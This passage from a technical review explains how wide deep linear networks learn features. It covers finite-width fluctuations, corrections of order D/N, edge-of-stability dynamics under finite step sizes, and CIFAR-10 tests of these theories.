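### Why wide deep networks depend on their history

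Suppose the width goes to infinity with ordinary random weights, as in the two-number theory. At any depth, the symmetry argument still applies to the first layer's weights, so with whitened inputs and a single linear target the predictor stays on the target line. The single number b therefore still determines the output, but no single kernel value is enough to determine how b will change.

The reason, as in the general DMFT, is the matrix between two hidden layers. After some training, this matrix equals its random initial value plus the sum of all its updates. The update at an earlier time t′ has the form g(t′)h(t′)ᵀ, where h is the activity of the layer below and g is the gradient arriving from above. When the matrix acts on the present activity h(t), that update contributes

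g(t′) [h(t′)·h(t)].

The overlap in brackets compares the hidden layer at two different times, so the theory has to store it for every pair of times.

The random initial part adds a second dependence on the past, which Chizat and colleagues derived for three layers of weights in their 2022 paper on deep linear networks. Multiplying a given vector by a large random matrix Z effectively produces a new, independent random vector. Multiplying this new vector by the transpose Zᵀ gives back the original vector plus another new one. Training passes signals forward through the matrix and gradients backward through its transpose, so each step creates new random vectors and also returns parts of old ones.

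They proved that the infinite-width limit is gradient descent on an infinitely large, deterministic linear network. Its weights are coefficients that measure how much of each random vector the layers contain. Its middle matrix is fixed and contains only zeros and ones, which encode how Z turns one vector into the next. The limit is exact, but it has infinitely many coordinates, compared with two for the two-layer network.

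Training changes each entry of the middle matrix very little. At a width of 10,000, the entries start with a typical size of 0.01 and change by about 0.0001. These changes still matter because they all push the output the same way, while the random initial entries largely cancel. Chizat and colleagues also showed that, in continuous time, the limiting predictor converges exponentially to a minimizer of the loss, and to the one with the smallest norm if there are several.

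Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derived a DMFT for deep linear networks of any depth. For a typical neuron in a middle layer, it gives

h(t) = u(t) + Σ_(t′<t) [R(t, t′) + ηγC(t, t′)] g(t′),

where u(t) is now a random signal instead of the target direction, and η is the step size. C(t, t′) is the overlap between two times from the layer below, and R(t, t′) is a response function, which accounts for the vectors that the random matrix returns. A similar equation describes the gradients. For 100 steps, each of these functions has up to 10,000 entries.

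This still takes much less computation than the general theory for nonlinear networks, which also needs an entry for every pair of examples. In a linear network, one can add up the training examples before passing the sum through the layers. Bordelon and Pehlevan used this property to let the width, the number of inputs and the number of examples grow together. Taking the width to infinity first recovers the usual infinite-width theory, which ignores effects of order D/N and P/N.

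Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, allow a limit of infinite depth as well. If the corrections are scaled by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, the training curves settle to a fixed shape as the network gets deeper. A larger γ makes these networks train faster, but the loss initially falls at the same rate, as in the two-layer case. The theory is more demanding for residual networks because the activities of all layers depend on one another, so the number of response functions grows as the square of the depth.

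### The first training step in a deep network

The history of a network that has taken only one step is short enough to calculate explicitly. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, did this for infinitely wide networks with any fixed set of n training examples. Before the step, the feature kernel of every hidden layer equals the inner products of the inputs, K. After one step of size η, the feature kernel of hidden layer ℓ is

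K + (η²dₗ/n²) K y yᵀ K, with dₗ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6,

where y is the vector of targets. The step adds one direction to the kernel, and the coefficient dₗ makes the addition larger in later layers: 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four.

These numbers are sums of squares because of the returning random vectors. The step updates both weight matrices below the second hidden layer, and each update changes that layer's activity. One moves the activity along the gradient g. The other reaches the layer after passing through the random matrix and its transpose, so it contributes g plus a new vector of the same length. The total change is 2g plus the new vector, and its squared length is 4 + 1 = 5 in units of |g|². In simulations of a network with ten hidden layers, 30 inputs and 10 examples, the coefficients approached the predicted values as the width increased.

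Stronger alignment in later layers does not necessarily improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin refitted the training data by kernel ridge regression, which penalizes large predictors, once with the feature kernel from before the step and once with the kernel from after it. The two fits differ only in scale. The new kernel enlarges every prediction by the same factor, which partly undoes the shrinkage from the penalty. Without a penalty, the fits are identical.

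A proof for uncorrelated inputs shows that no choice of layer, step size and penalty beats the original kernel with its best penalty, in the limit where n and D grow in proportion with n < D. The new kernel can do better when the inputs vary more along one direction and the target partly lies along it. If n = 0.2D and this direction has 11 times the variance of the others, the step provably helps when the squared overlap between the direction and the normalized target, divided by the noise variance, is between about 0.13 and 0.48. If the direction has only 1.25 times the variance of the others, the range is 5.5 to 7.2, so the noise must be much weaker for the same overlap.

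## How closely do finite networks trained with finite steps follow the theory?

The two-number description assumes infinitely many neurons and infinitely small steps. In a real network, the random weights don't average out exactly, so the predictor has small errors in directions other than the target. The steps may also be too large for gradient flow to describe training accurately. The matrix equations for β and M are exact at any width, so we can study a finite network by starting them from initial values slightly different from the infinite-width ones.

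### How a random start breaks the symmetry

Pick one off-target direction with unit vector v. From here on, let β⊥ be the predictor's component along v, a single number, and let q = uᵀMv be the kernel entry that links v to the target direction u. At infinite width both are zero. At finite width they start at

β⊥(0) = (1/γ)⟨a w_v⟩,  q(0) = ⟨w_u w_v⟩,

where w_v is a neuron's input weight along v. The typical sizes are, as before, 1/(γ√N) for β⊥ and 1/√N for q.

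Now put these into the matrix equations and drop products of small quantities. With c = √(1 + γ²b²) as before, the result is

dβ⊥/dt = −(1 + c)β⊥ + (b⋆ − b)q,

dq/dt = γ²(b⋆ − 2b)β⊥.

The first term shrinks the off-target error toward zero at the rate 1 + c, the kernel's off-target eigenvalue. The second term creates off-target error, because the random entry q diverts part of the learning into direction v while the network still has target left to learn. Subtracting the network's initial output makes β⊥ start at zero, but q is still nonzero, so the error appears during training.

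It dies out for two reasons. The source (b⋆ − b)q disappears as the network learns the target, and the pull toward zero gets stronger as the kernel grows. For small γ with the initial output subtracted, q stays constant and the solution is

β⊥ = q(0) b⋆ t e^(−2t),

which peaks at t = 0.5 with a height of 0.18 q(0)b⋆.

Late in training, the off-target error decays at rate 1 + c, more slowly than the on-target error, which decays at rate 2c. For γb⋆ = 10, these rates are 11.05 and 20.1, so at any finite width the little loss that remains is mostly off-target.

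The kernel entry q doesn't return to zero. Let I = γ∫(b⋆ − b)dt be the growth exponent from the exact solution. Differentiating shows that

q cosh I − γβ⊥ sinh I

stays constant in the linearised system. Since β⊥ ends at zero, q ends at q(0)/cosh I. For γb⋆ = 10 that is 43 percent of its initial value. Meanwhile the gap between the kernel's on-target and off-target eigenvalues has grown from 0 to 9.05, so the coupling barely tilts the top eigenvector. With 100 input coordinates and 10,000 neurons, the tilt away from the target is about 0.3 degrees.

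### Adding up the directions

Each off-target direction contributes a squared error of order 1/N, and there are D − 1 of them. In 2023, Bordelon and Pehlevan accordingly found an off-target contribution to the loss of order D/N. For training on P whitened examples, P takes the place of D. Their expansion for the expected squared error is

⟨|β⋆ − β|²⟩ ≈ (b⋆ − b)² + (1/N) × (on-target variance and mean correction) + ((D − 1)/N) × (variance per off-target direction).

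The mean correction is the shift in the average learning curve. It is of order 1/N because the random deviations, of size 1/√N, are positive as often as negative, so their direct effect averages to zero and only their squares and products remain.

Bordelon and Pehlevan state that this correction stays of order 1/N however many examples there are, and only the variance grows with P. That doesn't seem right. In the lazy limit we can check it, because M is then a fixed random matrix and the error is e^(−Mt)β⋆. Expanding to second order in the deviation of M from 2I gives an average on-target error of

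b⋆e^(−2t) [1 + (D + 3)t²/(2N)],

and an expected squared error of

b⋆²e^(−4t) [1 + 2(D + 3)t²/N].

Half of the excess comes from the shifted mean and half from the variance, and both halves grow with D, because each off-target error feeds back into the target direction through the same entry q that produced it. At fixed D the correction is still of order 1/N, and it does not change the overall D/N scaling of the loss.

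The bracket in the lazy formula is close to 1 only if t²D/N is small, so the expansion breaks down when D is comparable to N, or after a long enough time at any D/N. At D = N, the eigenvalues of the lazy kernel range from about 1 to 5 instead of clustering around 2. The slowest directions then dominate late in training, so the loss falls roughly as e^(−2t) instead of e^(−4t). A first-order correction in D/N can't turn one exponential into the other. For the late-time problem, Bordelon and Pehlevan suggested expanding the accumulated decay rate instead of the error, since a small change in the rate stays small. When D and N are comparable, one needs the theory from the previous section in which they grow together.

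The 2023 derivation also covers nonlinear and deep networks, but only at a physicist's level of rigour, and a formal proof would need further assumptions. It also takes a lot of computation. In general, it requires inverting a matrix with on the order of T⁴P⁴ entries for T time steps and P examples, which is 10¹² entries for 100 steps and 10 examples. For the two-layer linear network, the linearised equations give the off-target part without these calculations.

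### Why large γ reduces the variance

The table gives the expected squared error in one off-target direction, multiplied by N, when the network has learned half of a target with b⋆ = 1. The two middle columns separate the effects of the two random starting values.

| γ | From β⊥(0) | From q(0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0, initial output subtracted | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.028 | 0.30 |
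| 10 | 0.0114 | 0.0101 | 0.0215 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |

With 100 input coordinates and 1,000 neurons, the off-target directions together add 0.030 to the squared error at γ = 1 and 0.002 at γ = 10. The unlearned half of the target adds 0.25.

Part of the improvement is simple: the initial output is proportional to 1/γ. The rest comes from the speed of training. At large γ the target error is gone sooner, so q has less time to divert it, and the growing kernel removes what does leak. For very large γ the total approaches

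b⋆φ(1 − φ)/(γN),

where φ is the fraction learned. The fall is only as 1/γ, not 1/γ², because feature learning also amplifies the initial off-target error for a while. At γ = 100 it has grown about 3.5 times by the halfway point, from a very small start.

Bordelon and Pehlevan reached a similar explanation using DMFT. They calculated how much the kernel would vary if its fluctuations didn't affect the error and the error didn't affect the kernel. This uncoupled variance increases with γ, so it can't explain the reduction. The coupling over time reduces the variance through fast kernel growth and a fast-shrinking error.

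### Tests on small networks

Their cleanest test used 1,000 two-layer networks with 256 neurons each, trained on the same single example starting from different random weights. The neurons used tanh, a smooth nonlinear function that saturates for large inputs. The researchers also tracked the prediction at one test point whose normalised overlap with the training example was 0.5.

The squared deviations from the infinite-width solution scaled as 1/N for the predictions and the kernels, and the measured variances matched the theory quite accurately. The variance of the training error rose and then fell to zero, peaking earlier and lower for larger γ. The variance of the test prediction rose and did not fall again, because training no longer corrects the test output once the training error is zero. It settled at a lower level for larger γ.

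The variance of the NTK rose briefly and then fell. We can calculate the size of this fall in the linear version of the experiment. For one example of unit length, K² − 4γ²f² stays constant during training at any width, and its value differs between networks only because of their random initialization. Near the end of training, all networks have f = y, and a deviation in the initial kernel has shrunk to 2/K∞ of its original size, where K∞ is the final kernel. With N = 256, γ = 10 and y = 1, the kernel starts at 2 ± 0.125 and ends at 20.1 ± 0.012, so its relative spread drops from 6 percent to 0.06 percent.

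With a single example, the training error has no off-target directions. To test the effect of these directions, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained two-layer linear networks on P whitened examples, varying P while keeping the target vector's length at 1. The variance grew with P, and the leading-order theory stopped describing the loss once P was comparable to N. Training on the full input distribution gave the same pattern with D in place of P. Richer networks had less variance and followed the leading-order theory up to larger D/N.

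In a linear network of depth 4 trained on one example, stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error, which didn't happen with two layers. The variance of the feature kernels also built up from one layer to the next. But the final NTK variance still fell relative to the squared mean of the kernel as γ increased.

### Training with finite steps

Suppose that each step multiplies the gradient by ηNγ², so the time t advances by η per step. For one training example of length one, with activation h and error Δ = y − f, each neuron moves by

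a → a + ηγΔh,  h → h + ηγΔa.

Multiplying out and averaging over neurons gives the new prediction and kernel:

f → f + ηKΔ + η²γ²fΔ²,

K → K + 4ηγ²fΔ + η²γ²KΔ².

The terms proportional to η are the gradient-flow equations. The additional η² terms arise because both layers change in the same step, so their changes multiply. For the full input distribution, the same equations hold at infinite width with b and m in place of f and K.

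The first step already differs from gradient flow. At f = 0 the linear term in the kernel equation vanishes, so K changes only through the η² term. This term is the two-layer case of the target-aligned addition that Bhandarkar and Hanin calculated for deep networks, which is why theirs is also proportional to η². In their setting, this addition changes ridge-regression predictions noticeably only if η²ℓ³ is comparable to the number of input coordinates, where ℓ is the layer.

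Close to the target, Δ is small and the error equation becomes

Δ → (1 − ηK)Δ.

The error shrinks only if ηK is below 2, so the kernel must stay below 2/η. Under gradient flow the kernel ends at 2√(1 + γ²y²). This is below 2/η if

η < 1/√(1 + γ²y²),

which is the limit that Bordelon and Pehlevan give for training to avoid the edge. For γ = 1 and y = 1 the largest such η is 0.71, and for γ = 10 it is 0.0995.

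### At the edge of stability

Larger steps don't necessarily make training diverge. In many neural networks, the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays close to that value. This is called the edge of stability. When the training error is near zero, the sharpness equals the top eigenvalue of the NTK on the training examples, so in the one-example network we can track it by tracking K.

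The two-layer network reaches the edge because finite steps break the conservation law between f and K. Each step changes the old constant by

K² − 4γ²f² → (1 − η²γ²Δ²)² (K² − 4γ²f²).

Unless ηγ|Δ| exceeds √2, the quantity can only shrink. Large steps therefore lower the kernel that goes with a given prediction, but not without limit, since a² + h² is never smaller than 2|ah| and K is therefore at least 2γ|f|. A network that fits its example must have K ≥ 2γ|y|. It can be stable there only if 2γ|y| < 2/η, or

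ηγ|y| < 1.

For a narrow range of step sizes, the network converges even though gradient flow would end with a kernel above 2/η. For γ = 1, y = 1 and η = 0.8, gradient flow gives a final kernel of 2.83, above the threshold of 2.5. With finite steps, the first step takes f to 1.6, well past the target, and after a few oscillations the network settles at f = 1 with K = 2.04.

Once ηγ|y| exceeds 1, every zero-loss point is unstable. The kernel rises as the network learns, passes 2/η, and the error begins to alternate in sign. If K is at 2/η and the error is δ, the next pair of steps lowers the kernel by about 4ηγ²δ²(1 + η²γ²y²), which keeps the growth in check. The swings also drive K² − 4γ²f² to zero, so for a positive target K becomes 2γf and the pair of equations collapses to one:

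f → f [1 + ηγ(y − f)]².

With γ = 10, y = 1 and η = 0.11, the prediction ends up alternating between 0.66 and 1.25, and the kernel between 13.3 and 24.9. The threshold 2/η is 18.2, roughly midway between the two kernel values.

At ηγy ≈ 1.24 this two-step cycle becomes a four-step cycle. As ηγy increases further, more doublings lead to chaos, and above 2 the equation can diverge. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023) analysed the same network with an effective width that corresponds to 1/γ², and found the same critical step size and period-doubling route to chaos. In realistic architectures they saw period doubling with synthetic data, but only a remnant of it with real data.

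Bordelon and Pehlevan trained ensembles of two-layer networks of width 500 on one example with y = 1. For small γ, the kernel levelled off before reaching the edge at 2/η. For large γ, it rose to the edge and oscillated around it, as the infinite-width equations predicted. The variance between networks could fall during training, and it kept falling after they had reached the edge, despite the oscillations. This may be because large steps shrink K² − 4γ²f², which is constant under gradient flow. In the linear network, the random initial kernel affects the later relation between f and K through this quantity, so large steps erase that effect.

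### How general is the edge?

The shrinking constant in two-layer networks is one case of a more general effect. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) studied linear networks of any depth that learn a low-rank matrix. They proved that when the step size exceeds the stability limit, the difference in squared size between layers, which gradient flow conserves, shrinks steadily to zero if that difference starts small enough. The proof requires the step size to be at most √2 times the limit.

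They also calculated that, at a balanced minimum, a mode of strength s has sharpness L s^(2−2/L) in a network of L weight layers. With s = 1, a four-layer network therefore reaches the edge of stability at half the step size of a two-layer one. At step size η, only modes whose sharpness exceeds 2/η oscillate, so a network's weak modes can converge while its strong ones continue to oscillate.

Not every network reaches the edge. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives a formula for the change in loss that forces the curvature toward 2/η, and describes this as what full-batch gradient descent does from arbitrary starting weights. The linear network is a useful check on how broadly to read that claim. With γ = 1, y = 1 and η = 0.1, its kernel ends at about 2.8, far below 2/η = 20, because the error shrinks to nearly zero before the kernel can grow that large. Kalra and colleagues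 likewise found that the sharpness of ReLU networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from large initial weights never reached the edge, even when the loss had dropped below 0.00001.

When a network does reach the edge, gradient flow no longer describes its training. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes a different continuous-time model for this regime that reproduces gradient descent's loss spikes and sharpness oscillations with small discrepancies.

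### Width and step size together

The limit η < 1/√(1 + γ²y²) doesn't contain N. If γ stays fixed as the network gets wider, the largest safe step should stay about the same, so a step size tuned on a small network could be reused on a large one. Under the NTK parameterization, γ falls as 1/√N, so the final kernel gets smaller with width and the limit on η rises.

In 2025, Bordelon and Pehlevan studied deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and number of examples are all comparable. With γ fixed, the best learning rate hardly changed as width increased and the loss improved, whereas under the NTK parameterization it increased with width. In their formula for the test error, the variance from limited width has a prefactor D/(Nγ²), the same combination that appears in the squared length of the random initial predictor. Limited width also affects the average prediction and slows training,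 and averaging over many networks does not remove these effects.

Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) tracked the NTK's top eigenvalue in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*. With γ fixed, it rose to the edge of stability along nearly the same curve at every width, and its value predicted the largest stable learning rate. Under the NTK parameterization, the curves depended strongly on width.

They also considered networks with as many outputs as inputs, or some other fixed ratio C/D. After one step in a two-layer network, with plentiful data and a large width, the leading relative change in the top eigenvalue is

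(D/N) [√χ + χ/(γ²(1 + √χ))],  with χ = C/D.

The eigenvalue here is that of a weight matrix's covariance, not of the NTK. For χ = 1 and a network ten times as wide as its input, the correction is 15 percent at γ = 1 and about 10 percent at γ = 10, so feature learning removes only part of it.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

In 2023, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a more practical network, a convolutional network with ReLU neurons and six layers of weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.2, a squared-error loss and batches of 256 images. For each width, they trained eight copies from different random initial weights, using the same batches in the same order. Averaging the copies' outputs removes most of the random variation between them, so any remaining effect of width is systematic.

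Wider networks did better both individually and when their outputs were averaged, so narrow networks weren't just noisier versions of wide ones. Narrow networks trained more slowly. The rate of an exponential fitted to the averaged training loss changed linearly with 1/N at large widths, but clearly deviated from this trend at widths around 100 and below. Rescaling time by the fitted rate made the training curves of the averaged networks overlap.

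Wider networks consistently had lower variance, as the theory predicts, when compared at equal training accuracy of the averaged networks. At a fixed time, their variance was higher because they were further along in training.

In the two-layer linear network, averaging over fast and slow networks can produce such a slowdown. The average kernel starts at exactly 2I at every width, but the averaged curve still falls more slowly than the infinite-width one. For the convolutional network, Bordelon and Pehlevan suspect that a smaller average NTK is the main cause. They did not calculate the rate from the theory, which would have been impractical for a network and dataset of this size, so the experiment supports the 1/N scaling but does not test a quantitative prediction. The linear dependence on 1/N held well on a subset of 64 images, which fits the idea that the leading correction becomes less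 accurate with more data.

They also varied γ in networks of width 64, with ten copies of each. Larger γ reduced the variance between copies throughout training and greatly changed how well the last layer's kernel aligned with the labels, but accuracy hardly changed over this range of γ.

Lauditi and colleagues studied how width affects the singular values of one weight matrix inside residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the values stayed where they were at random initialization, but a few moved far away from the rest, in much the same way at width 256 as at width 2,048. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet and in GPT-style language models, which have far more outputs, training reshaped the whole distribution of singular values. A theory with a few learned directions on top of frozen random weights does not describe this change.
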